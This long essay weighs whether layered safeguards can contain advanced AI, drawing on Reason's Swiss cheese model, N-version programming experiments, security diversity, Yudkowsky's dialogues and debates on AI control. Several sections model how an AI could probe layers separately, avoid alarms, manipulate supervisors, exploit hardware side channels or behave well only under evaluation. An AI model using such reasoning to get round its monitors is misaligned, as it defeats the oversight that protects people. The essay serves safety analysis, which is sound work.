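# Do layered safeguards work against advanced AI? The dispute over correlated failure and adversarial optimisation

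## The Swiss cheese model and the arithmetic of independent failures

Defence in depth means protecting people from a hazard with several imperfect safeguards, so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. Nuclear plants, airliners and hospitals all rely on it. Many AI developers and researchers plan to make advanced AI safe in much the same way. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, use other software to monitor its behaviour, and keep people in a position to shut it down. They hope that these safeguards, or layers, will rarely all fail at the same time.

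Critics of the plan, drawing on what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about computer security, reply that a capable enough AI would search out the cases in which every layer fails. Part of this dispute is about AI, and part is about the Swiss cheese model and the arithmetic of independent failures, which engineers were already debating decades ago.

### Reason's model

The Swiss cheese model comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error* (2000), he compared the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer, and each hole is a set of conditions in which that layer fails. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

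Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and rule violations of people operating the system, and their effects usually pass quickly. Latent conditions, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a ward with too few nurses, come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years.

The layers in the Swiss cheese model came from the nuclear industry and predate the cheese metaphor. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the cheese a few years later. The nuclear industry calls this layering defence in depth, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes as "layers of overlapping provisions" that compensate for a failure before it harms anyone.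 Nuclear Engineering International lists five levels in the agency's scheme, from preventing departures from normal operation to limiting the radiological consequences of an accident.

Reactor designers choose safeguards that work on different principles to avoid a single fault that disables them all. Some of the hardware examples in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) show how this works. To stop the chain reaction quickly, shutdown rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons. If the rods jam, operators can inject borated water, which also absorbs neutrons but works without them. If that fails too and the fuel melts, a concrete containment still stands between the fuel and nearby towns.

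Stacking layers on one system differs from a portfolio approach, in which researchers spread their effort over several safety methods because nobody knows which will work. Ten research projects, each with a one in ten chance of producing a method that works, give about a 65% chance of at least one success if their outcomes are independent. Developers can then adopt the method that works, provided they can tell which it is. In a stack, all the layers run together on the same system, and at least one must work every time a dangerous case comes up. Correlation also hurts a portfolio, because if all ten projects rest on the same mistaken idea, the chance of at least one success falls back towards 10%.

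### Did Reason assume independence?

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on the metaphor's use in medicine, describes layers whose holes open and close at random, and a hazard that reaches the patient when the holes happen to align. This description makes it easy to read the model as pure chance, and then to assume that the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing.

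Reason never stated in *Human error* that the layers are independent, and he described mishaps as "far from being random" because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He came closest to assuming independence ten years earlier, in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), where he called the chance that an isolated act gets through every layer of a well-protected system "vanishingly small". But he was explaining why accidents happen anyway, which he attributed to one failure high up in an organisation turning into many different weaknesses lower down. Bad training, for instance, can produce excessive workload, time pressure and ignorance of the system.

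Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argued that an organisation's safety culture can affect every slice at once, both by opening holes and by leaving known ones open. One of his cases was Barings Bank. Shortly before it collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the accounts of their Singapore trading office, but they kept treating other matters as more pressing.

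Reason accepted that one hidden condition could open holes in several layers, and he made such a condition central to his account of large disasters. But he thought only culture could spread widely enough through a well-defended system to make the holes much more likely to line up, because the layers are so diverse and scattered. This claim looks too strong. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on bad culture. Three checks guard against operating on the wrong side of a patient: the labelling of the X-ray, a mark that surgeon and patient agree on when they first meet, and a review of the record in the operating room. An emergency can defeat all three if the patient arrives unconscious, a hurried technician hangs the film backwards, and the surgeon has no time to notice.

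In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, which defends the model against two of its critics, Hopkins (2023) wrote that the chance of all the barriers failing together is tiny provided they are independent. He conceded in a footnote that barriers often are not fully independent, and added that this is no fault of the model. That seems right, because a drawing of slices and holes contains no probabilities. Anyone who multiplies failure rates together has to justify assuming independence on other grounds. In the nuclear industry, engineers have to design for independence. IAEA guidance on small modular reactors cites experience that anyone applying defence in depth must take full account of whether the levels are independent enough.

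### The sums

Suppose ten layers each fail in one case out of ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same case is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one fails they all do, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the layers add nothing. Each layer's failure rate is the same in both situations, so testing the layers separately cannot reveal which one holds.

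Correlated failure, in which layers fail together more often than independence predicts, requires no enemy. It does not even require any contact between the layers. It is enough that some cases are harder than others. Write θ(x) for the chance that a layer fails on case x, and let every layer have the same θ. Suppose also, generously, that on any given case the layers fail independently of one another. Two layers then both fail on case x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all the cases that come up gives

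P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over cases. The first term on the right is the answer that one gets by multiplying the two average failure rates. The second is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty changes from case to case. It can never be negative, and it is zero only when every case is equally hard. For layers that share the same θ, then, the independence sum is too hopeful whenever difficulty varies at all.

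As an invented example, suppose θ is 0.02 on nine tenths of cases and 0.82 on the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, so each layer still fails one time in ten. But two layers fail together with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, in the illustration | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
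|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% | 10% |

This happens because a case that gets past one layer is probably a hard one, which raises the second layer's chance of failing from 10% to about 68%. Extra layers still help, and ten of them reduce the overall failure rate from 10% to 1.4%. But if the layers were independent, ten would reduce it to one in ten billion, a rate that would take 105 layers of this kind to reach.

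### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers ran into the problem in practice after some of them proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, their joint failure rate shrinks with every version added. Enthusiasts even suggested that mail-order code from hobbyists would be good enough.

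Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further random tests and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

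Individually, the programs were highly reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Shared teachers cannot explain the correlation, because one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected under independence.

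The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles at which this happens. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Some inputs were difficult for everybody, which closely fits the θ formula.

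Knight and Leveson limited their result to the one application they had tested and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. No test defeated all 27 programs, but multiplying the programs' individual failure rates underestimated how often they failed together by a factor of about ten. Bishop reports that critics objected to the use of students, and he adds a technical concern. The interceptor problem is full of "or" conditions, which hide internal errors most of the time and then expose them in several programs at once, so it may be close to a worst case. Later experiments that lacked this feature still found dependent failures. In a NASA experiment with twenty versions, the average group of three failed only four times less often than a single program. A flight-control experiment with a stricter development process did better, with an improvement of about thirteen times. The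 size of the effect depends on the task and on how carefully people work, but it did not disappear in either experiment.

### When the threat is an attacker

Bugs do not choose their moment, and burglars do. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried the theory over to computer security, taking as their example two intrusion detectors, A and B, that watch the same network. The detectors can now have different weaknesses, so each has its own θ, and the formula becomes

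P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that get past A also tend to get past B, and if A and B have identical θ, it reduces to the variance in the earlier formula. When the covariance is negative, the pair misses fewer attacks than independent detectors with the same miss rates would. If each detector caught everything the other missed, no attack would get past both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advised choosing each layer for its strength against the threats most likely to get through the others, which may mean passing over the two detectors with the best individual scores.

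How much redundancy helps against an attacker depends on the attack. The internet's address system, for example, relies on thirteen root servers. Fires and floods at thirteen distant sites are close to independent. An intruder who has to guess a separate password for each server faces about thirteen times the work of breaking into one. But an intruder who finds one defect that opens a back door in all of them faces hardly more work than for one. If a single corrupted server can mislead the rest, having thirteen only gives the intruder more places to start.

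Littlewood and Strigini argued, against some security engineers, that probability applies to deliberate attacks because the defender is still uncertain about who will attack, how and when. But they saw a difference from accidental failures. Intruders who discover a hole may use it intensively until somebody closes it, and the mix of attacks "is under the control of attackers". The two miss rates and the covariance are averages over that mix, so an attacker who changes the mix changes every term in the formula.

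In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker learns which tenth of cases is hard and sends only those. The layers have not changed, but each now fails 82% of the time, two fail together 67% of the time, and all ten fail together 13.7% of the time, ten times as often as before. Yet the failures are now independent in the strict sense, because every case is equally hard and the variance in difficulty is zero, so a defender who checked the attacker's cases for correlated failure would find none.

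Correlation describes how much safeguards tend to fail on the same cases, given a particular distribution of cases. Adversarial optimisation changes that distribution by searching for inputs or plans that defeat the safeguards. Layers that rarely fail together on ordinary cases could therefore fail together often under such a search. How often they do depends on whether any cases defeat every layer and how good the searcher is at finding them.

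## The case against relying on layers

The argument against relying on layers has three premises. A route, here, means any input or plan that could lead to the harm.

1. Every layer has holes.
2. Some routes pass through a hole in every layer.
3. A capable optimiser chooses its route, and it looks for one that gets through.

If all three are true, multiplying the layers' failure rates on ordinary cases does not give the chance that such an optimiser gets through them all.

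Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since people stack layers only because each one is imperfect. The second does not follow from the first, because one layer may catch what another misses. The third depends on how capable the optimiser is and whether it is trying to cause harm at all. Even if all three hold, layers could still be worth having, because the argument only rules out trusting a calculation that assumes the layers fail independently.

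Yudkowsky developed this argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded. In it, Coral, a computer security professional, explains her trade to Amber, a philanthropist, and they discuss passwords, keys and codes. The comparison with Swiss cheese comes from other people.

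### Inputs that chance never finds

Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that takes one-kilobyte inputs, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, and it receives a billion inputs every second. If the inputs arrive at random, the average wait for the first misbehaviour is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But an intelligent adversary who understands the program may be able to find a bad input on purpose. Amber concludes that the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but that the optimisation is what matters, because something is selecting for strange states that would otherwise come up only by accident.

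The dialogue does not explain how anyone could find something so rare. Yudkowsky gave an example in *AI safety mindset*, a page on the reference site Arbital. A builder protects a twenty-character password with a fortress, a room that takes twelve keys to open, bodyguards, and a mathematical proof that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer works out the password by timing the answers. The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first characters are correct.

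If the password's 20 characters are all lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Someone who can find it one letter at a time needs at most 20 × 26 = 520 different guesses, though each must be repeated many times to average out the noise. The fortress and the bodyguards make no difference, because the attack bypasses them. If the program took equally long to reject every wrong guess, the attacker would again face all 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. The difficulty of finding a bad input therefore depends much less on how rare it is than on whether the attacker can tell a nearly successful attempt from a hopeless one.

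Ordinary testing is more like waiting for failures to occur by chance than deliberately searching for them. In the dialogue's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral complains that companies commonly fix the bugs that crash their systems in testing, ship the product, and learn too late about holes that "only show up under adverse optimization pressure". She accepts that fixing bugs as they appear may be the best use of limited resources for software that handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone.

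### Seven keys and twenty codes

Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the decryption key elsewhere on the disk, so that a thief has to steal two things. When Coral asks why she doesn't hide seven keys in seven places, Amber feels that this would be silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the chance of getting the seventh key "is not conditionally independent" of the chance of getting the first two. A thief who has the file and its key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can collect the other keys the same way. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

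Invented numbers can illustrate Amber's intuition. Suppose a thief has a one in ten chance of finding each key separately, and the code for each hiding place has a one in a hundred chance of containing a bug that exposes the whole disk. The thief gets in 10.9% of the time with one key, 3.0% with two and 6.8% with seven, although multiplying the chances of finding each of the seven keys gives only one in ten million. From the third key onwards, the code for each new key adds more risk than the key removes.

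Coral's solution is not to store the passwords. The system keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the system hashes what they type and compares the two hashes. A thief who reads the file still has no password to type. Coral's design therefore removes Amber's assumption that nobody can read both the file and the key. Yudkowsky regards removing assumptions like this as the deeper half of the "security mindset", a term he took from the security expert Bruce Schneier. He calls the easier half ordinary paranoia, imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time.

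In Coral's other example, someone who doesn't understand cryptography invents twenty clever-looking codes and applies them all in sequence, confident that they can't all be breakable. She predicts that an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon. This is plausible partly because one amateur is likely to make the same mistakes twenty times. But the example also depends on every code being bad. If one of the twenty were a strong modern cipher with its own secret key, the stack would normally be about as hard to break as that cipher.

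But adding a layer can do harm. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters by passing them through a series of wheels. Arbital recounts that its designers later added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels to be scrambled again. This made the code more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, a regularity that codebreakers found extremely useful.

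Yudkowsky objects to stacks in which no layer could be expected to hold by itself, not to all layering. Coral wants "a primary line of defense that is supposed to just work", but she thinks it can be wise to have fallbacks behind it, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to aim at. Her own design relies first on hashing the passwords. Behind the hash, she adds a file system that keeps outsiders away from the password file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash, and a salt, which is random text mixed into each password before hashing, in case a user has picked a weak one.

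### Counting routes

Whether enough mediocre layers could stop a perfect searcher, one who can see which routes to a harm are open, depends on how many routes there are. In an illustration with invented numbers, there are a million routes, and each layer independently leaves a tenth of them open. Three layers then leave about 1,000 routes open. Someone trying routes at random would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but a perfect searcher would always succeed.

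The perfect searcher fails only if no route is open at all. With N routes and k layers, its chance of success is

P(at least one open route) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻ᵏ)ᴺ

which gives these results for a million routes:

| Number of layers | Open routes, on average | Success of one random try | Success of a perfect searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | practically 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0001% | 63% |
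| 7 | 0.1 | 0.00001% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001% | 0.01% |

Layers can defeat a search when there are few routes. Seven layers leave an average of 0.1 open routes, so about nine times in ten even a perfect searcher would find nothing. But Coral's example has 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs, and with that many routes it would take about 2,400 layers to get down to a single open one. Her program is already extraordinarily reliable by ordinary standards. Leaving only 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs would take 2,300 layers of this kind, and a searcher would still have all of those to look for.

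The figure of 2,400 is only rough, because it was calculated as if each layer's holes were scattered at random among the inputs. Most one-kilobyte inputs are gibberish or trivial variations on each other, and a layer that blocks one input will often block its variations too. One good layer can also close a whole class of routes, as hashing does for attacks that rely on reading the password file. Layers that share a weakness, however, leave more routes open than random scattering would. Nobody has counted the distinct routes open to an advanced AI, and without a rough count we can learn little from the number of layers.

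Real searchers also fall somewhere between random and perfect. One that tests routes at random needs about ten times as many tries for each added layer, so layers delay it even when some routes through them are open. A participant in an online discussion of the Swiss cheese model similarly wrote that an AI can coordinate failures so that unlikely events become probable, but that AI progress is gradual enough that layers should remain useful over some range of ability.

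### Small flaws in combination

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, described how an attacker can succeed without finding any single serious flaw. A program might have a dozen vulnerabilities, none of which causes real trouble in ordinary use. An attacker might find all twelve and chain them in a way nobody had thought of. Checking each flaw individually would not reveal the chain. Twelve flaws make 4,083 combinations of two or more, not counting the different orders in which an attacker might use them.

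MIRI's dialogue includes a real case of an apparently harmless flaw, taken from the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often used a made-up return address at a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking that any replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive them, including bounced messages that contained bank account details and information about military bases in Iraq. Coral advises fixing oddities like this without first working out whether anyone could exploit them, because that approach works only for people who are clever enough to get the answer right.

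Programs written in C often contain errors that let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory, and engineers have spent decades adding separate layers of protection against this. Stack canaries are secret values that reveal tampering when they change. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves things around in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where they are. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the computer from running data as if it were code. In an online debate about combining AI safety methods, one participant pointed out that each of these has a well-known bypass. A bug that leaks the contents of memory can defeat both canaries and ASLR, and attackers get around DEP by combining fragments of the program's own code. The participant thought that anyone who believes such patches add up to a complete fix should explain how they complement each other, and that the real solution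 might be to stop using C.

Another participant replied that the AI equivalent of not using C would be not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. That did not seem to be an option, so the participant thought patches that slow failures down or make them less likely were worth having. The first participant partly agreed, saying that the memory protections help but are not generally enough against "overwhelming optimization pressure". The history of Windows supports the reply. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing* describes how Microsoft kept adding protections such as ASLR and DEP, and exploitation became harder. Earlier waves of attacks also faded once changes in software made them less profitable. However, an AI that wants to escape one particular company's control cannot switch to an easier target, as an attacker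 who wants money can.

LWN (2026), a Linux news site, carried a bleaker forecast, in which four layers of sandboxes and similar barriers are "an iterated version of the same problem" to an AI agent, and agents will soon produce attacks that get through the whole chain. If that is right, the attempts needed to beat each layer add up rather than multiply. With seven layers that each stop nine attempts in ten, an attacker who learns only whether a complete attack has worked needs about ten million attempts. An attacker who can solve the layers separately, and keep each solution while working on the next, needs about seventy. Defenders can raise that number by revealing as little as possible about why an attempt failed, and by choosing layers so that the trick that beats one exposes the attacker to another.

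### An AI that does not want to cause harm

Yudkowsky would prefer to make the third premise false. If an AI isn't looking for a route to harm, it matters much less how many routes are open. He therefore argued on Arbital that the first line of defence should always be an AI that doesn't want to hurt people or get around their other precautions. Putting the AI in a concrete bunker lined with explosives might still be sensible, in case that first line turns out to be flawed.

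He reached this view by comparing three grades of security. The first stops your little brother from reading your files. The second stops a major government, and is achievable with enormous effort, at least to the point where the government has to send a burglar because it can't get in over the internet. The third would stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, from getting what it wants. He thinks people cannot achieve this, and couldn't be sure they had even if they did. Human supervisors are one weak point, because an AI that can communicate with them may be able to manipulate them. The hardware is another, because researchers have found that a computer's patterns of memory access can transmit signals on mobile phone frequencies. A metal enclosure would block those signals, but the designers may have overlooked something else.

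Yudkowsky also proposed the Omni Test, a check on whether an AI would hurt us if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, only its lack of ability is protecting us, and its designers are running a search that will harm them if it ever finds anything. MIRI's dialogue applies the same thinking to an AI that improves itself overnight. Developers should have the AI measure its own improvement and stop at a set threshold until a programmer approves, rather than rely on a guess that it will improve slowly enough for somebody to notice. Likewise, an AI should wait for permission before using a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator saying "no" in time.

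This argument is strongest for an AI that outclasses people as much as people outclass mice. It gives much less reason to reject layers around a system that is only somewhat better than its overseers at finding loopholes. The password analogy is also incomplete, because Coral can tell Amber to hash passwords only because good hash functions already exist, and nobody has an equally trusted way to build an AI that doesn't want to cause harm. Yudkowsky recognises this, and wrote that most previous attempts at AI safety had failed to be complete solutions and that the next would probably fail too. He thought that a security professional asked for an operating system that had to stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should ask the client not to let the world's fate depend on it. That gives little help to a developer who intends to build advanced AI anyway and must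 decide what to do with the imperfect methods available.

A commenter on the page raised a different difficulty, writing that it is reasonable to assume that something designed to maximise a target may do so extremely well, but "considerably more speculative" to assume that training a system to do anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence. A reply in the same thread pointed to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced human beings who want many other things. But humans are a single example, and critics also dispute whether training resembles an adversary at all. The third premise holds only if developers build a system that searches for ways around its safeguards, and the arithmetic of keys and routes does not show that they will.

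### Containing an AI that is already badly aimed

Some researchers have proposed stacking methods because no single one looks good enough. Cleo Nardo's *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (2022) suggested throwing "every half-baked protocol we have" at an AGI. In one example, the AI would rank actions with a penalty for large effects on the world, then choose at random from the top 1% instead of taking the best. It would communicate only through a one-kilobyte text channel, and people would inspect a simplified version of its neural network. Nardo was not sure that this would work, and noted that each addition might make the AI less useful. One reason given for the idea was the Swiss cheese model, under which using twenty unreliable methods is like rolling the dice twenty times, and at least one should stop a failure.

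This calculation again assumes that failures are independent, and a commenter objected that most ideas for aligning AI fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons. Somebody else replied that a well-constructed combination should keep all the guarantees of its parts, so it will work if any one of them works. This is the same argument as the one about one strong cipher among twenty, and it has the same limits. A further comment gave tools for reading or changing an AI's internal workings as a possible exception, because an AI that got hold of them could use them to modify itself and become more dangerous.

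A third commenter thought the Swiss cheese model was the wrong picture because it starts with a system that works, such as an aircraft in flight, and adds layers to protect it from accidents. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would still be misaligned if developers prevented every accident. The commenter added that nobody would design a working fusion reactor by combining all the features of twenty designs that don't work.

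The reply was that this objection confuses two jobs. Some methods are meant to give an AI goals that people would be happy for it to pursue. Others, such as confining the AI or limiting its effects, are meant to protect people if its goals are wrong, and layers of these methods don't have to make it friendly. I find the reply convincing as a defence of containment, but containment has to keep working for as long as the AI is trying to get around it.

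If a stack of safeguards lets through one attempt in a thousand, an AI that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The layers provide lasting safety only if someone responds to a blocked attempt by switching the AI off or correcting it before it tries again.

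## The case for layers and portfolios

When MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, it was working on a mathematical theory of safe AI. In an online discussion of its plans, someone asked what its backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong. One participant knew of a theorem in a major journal that was found to be false after a student tried to implement it. Another proposed the usual remedy of several levels of security, so that a mistake in one would not make the whole system fail.

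A sceptic answered that a superhuman AI could model its guards well enough to predict where they had put their tripwires. The sceptic added that the AI would also find a single point of failure they had never thought of, making perfect correlation between the layers "a virtual certainty". The defender accused the sceptic of "ascribing magical powers" to the AI, and maintained that an extra layer always helps unless the layers' failures are perfectly correlated or the layers weaken one another.

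As far as it goes, this is correct. The chance of beating two layers, A and B, is

P(beats A and B) = P(beats A) × P(beats B, given that it beat A)

which is smaller than the chance of beating A alone whenever the last factor is below 1. But a factor of 0.99 meets that condition, and a layer that stops one in a hundred of the attempts that get past the others does very little.

Yudkowsky, who took part in the discussion, thought it "stupid" for a person to match wits with a hostile AI over a text channel. He saw more use in automatic checks that would stop an AI as soon as it began looking for ways to deceive its programmers, and in people watching for warning signs. He called these "fallback strategies rather than core strategies" and thought they were valuable because they can reveal an unsafe approach while there is still time to abandon it. He feared that developers would instead fix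 whatever had set off the alarm and declare the AI back on track. The checks would also have to survive the AI rewriting its own code, so the AI would have to prefer being suspended to continuing, and nobody knew how to build an AI with that preference.

Another commenter pointed out that the two sides were answering different questions. Several defences are certainly safer than one, but Yudkowsky's point, as this commenter understood it, was that no set of defences around an AI with badly designed goals would be safe enough to justify building it. The commenter found that plausible, but was not convinced that an AI with well-designed goals would be safe enough either, or that anyone could build one.

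Invented numbers show how both claims can be true. Suppose an AI, if built, has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and an extra layer would stop one in five of the disasters that get past the existing ones. The layer reduces the risk to 40%, which is an improvement but still far too high. Getting the risk below 1% would take 18 such layers, even if each new one worked as well as the last. A developer who is going to build the AI anyway should add the layer. But if the layer also raises the chance that somebody builds the AI from 50% to 70%, the overall risk of disaster rises from 25% to 28%.

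### What the AI knows about its safeguards

One advocate of stacking safety methods compared AI with bridges. Engineers give a bridge wide safety margins and spare supports instead of trying to make it indestructible, so when one part gives way, the others carry the load. The advocate wrote the risk from N independent methods as (1 − p(failure))ᴺ, which is actually the chance that every method works. The correct formula is p(failure)ᴺ.

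The advocate admitted that assuming the safeguards would fail independently was too optimistic, because a powerful misaligned AI might defeat them all at once. But such an AI would not know exactly which safeguards surrounded it, and could not easily find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards would also limit its ability to search for ways to defeat the others, for instance by restricting its memory and computing power.

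An AI that can test the layers one at a time needs only about 100 tries to get through ten independent layers that each let through one try in ten. But about 90 of those tries fail, and each failure is an opportunity to catch it. If a failed try raises the alarm with probability d, and the alarm ends the search, the AI's chance of getting through k layers that each let through a fraction p of tries is

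[p / (p + (1 − p)d)]ᵏ

With ten layers and p = 0.1, this gives:

| Chance that a failed try raises the alarm | Chance that the AI gets through all ten layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.003% |

An alarm that detects only one in twenty failed tries greatly reduces an AI's chance of getting through. Limiting the number of tries also helps. Without an alarm, an AI allowed 100 tries gets through about 55% of the time, while one allowed 50 gets through only about 2.5% of the time.

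Large numbers of attackers are also less of a problem than they might seem. In *Defense in Depth*, a mathematical study from the RAND Corporation, Lohn (2019) found that the number of defences required grows more slowly than the number of attackers. In the example above, defending against ten times as many attackers, all guessing blindly, takes just one more layer.

However, an AI may be able to learn about its safeguards without interacting with them. Readers discussed this in the comments on Nanda (2025), *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. One reader compared safeguards to extra pieces in chess, and said he could beat Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, if it started without its queen. The reply was that Stockfish had trained for ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligence would have trained in a world that contains these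 safeguards, and could reason about how to deal with them. Another reader mentioned a version of the chess program Leela built to play without a queen, which reportedly performs at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the players have. The upper end of that range is grandmaster strength. A handicap may therefore be much less of a problem for an opponent that has practised with it.

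If developers keep their safeguards secret, outsiders cannot look for flaws in them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky advised showing safety schemes to outside experts, because people are reluctant to search hard for problems in their own designs. Google DeepMind's published plan does not rely on secrecy either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving the testers who attack a system full knowledge of its protections, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Layered safeguards that survive such a test are much more reassuring than ones nobody outside the company has seen.

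Yudkowsky used an idea from logic to explain a problem with the comparison to bridges. An engineer has to find a design that stands up, while a security designer has to find one that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. A design that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next.

### A range of ability in which layers work

Layered safeguards don't have to stop an AI that can find every gap in them if developers won't face one for some time. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. For now, they therefore plan only for the abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and test their methods as they go. They focus on AI that is at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks,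 and leave new risks from superintelligence for future work.

Shah and colleagues' assumption is about the size of the steps in AI progress, not how quickly they come. They think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration, leaving people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. They propose having AI do more of the safety work. That may be the only way to keep up, but it makes the safeguards depend on systems that could share the faults they are supposed to catch.

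A stack can also weaken much faster than its individual layers. Suppose an AI gets past each of ten independent layers 10% of the time, and a more capable successor does so 50% of the time. The chance of getting past all ten rises from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand, a nearly ten-million-fold increase from a fivefold increase at each layer. If the successor gets past each layer 70% of the time, almost 3% of its attempts get through the whole stack, and at 90% more than a third do. Developers who rely on gradual progress therefore need to retest the whole stack at every step and be willing to stop when it fails.

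Those tests may make a system look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. Nanda wrote in 2025 that models could already tell when they were being evaluated. The case for gradual progress holds for systems slightly stronger than those developers have tested, as long as the tests show how the systems would behave outside testing. It gives little reassurance about a system that has learned to behave well only when watched.

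### Is training an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, thinks security is the wrong model for much of the problem. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a neural network usually does little damage, but swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually makes it produce nonsense or creates a serious vulnerability.

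More importantly, nobody is attacking the training process. A computer security method that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, does not adapt to defeat an alignment technique. Pope therefore regards a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time as very close to a full solution.

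Pope also argued that good values cannot require perfect resistance to attack, since extreme pain or starvation could make even very moral people behave badly. People with good values try to avoid such situations, and an AI with good values might likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt it. Pope thought ChatGPT already showed weak signs of this. Users try to trick it into breaking its rules, but it does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would let it break them.

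Pope conceded that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that security thinking would then apply. He thought researchers should work on building an AI that does not exploit loopholes in its instructions. In his view they had already made enormous progress, mostly by using large models that had learned sensible ways to generalise from limited instructions. A critic agreed that training itself is neutral, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Whether this search produces an adversary depends on the training data and on how developers score the results. The critic thought that most such choices would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so developers need security thinking before they start training.

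The two disagree mainly about how often training goes wrong. Pope's comparison is right about a single training run, but his figure of 99% still leaves a 1% chance of creating an adversary. If developers used the technique on 50 systems with independent outcomes, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one was misaligned. Layers around the systems would then be needed, even if training did not resemble an attack.

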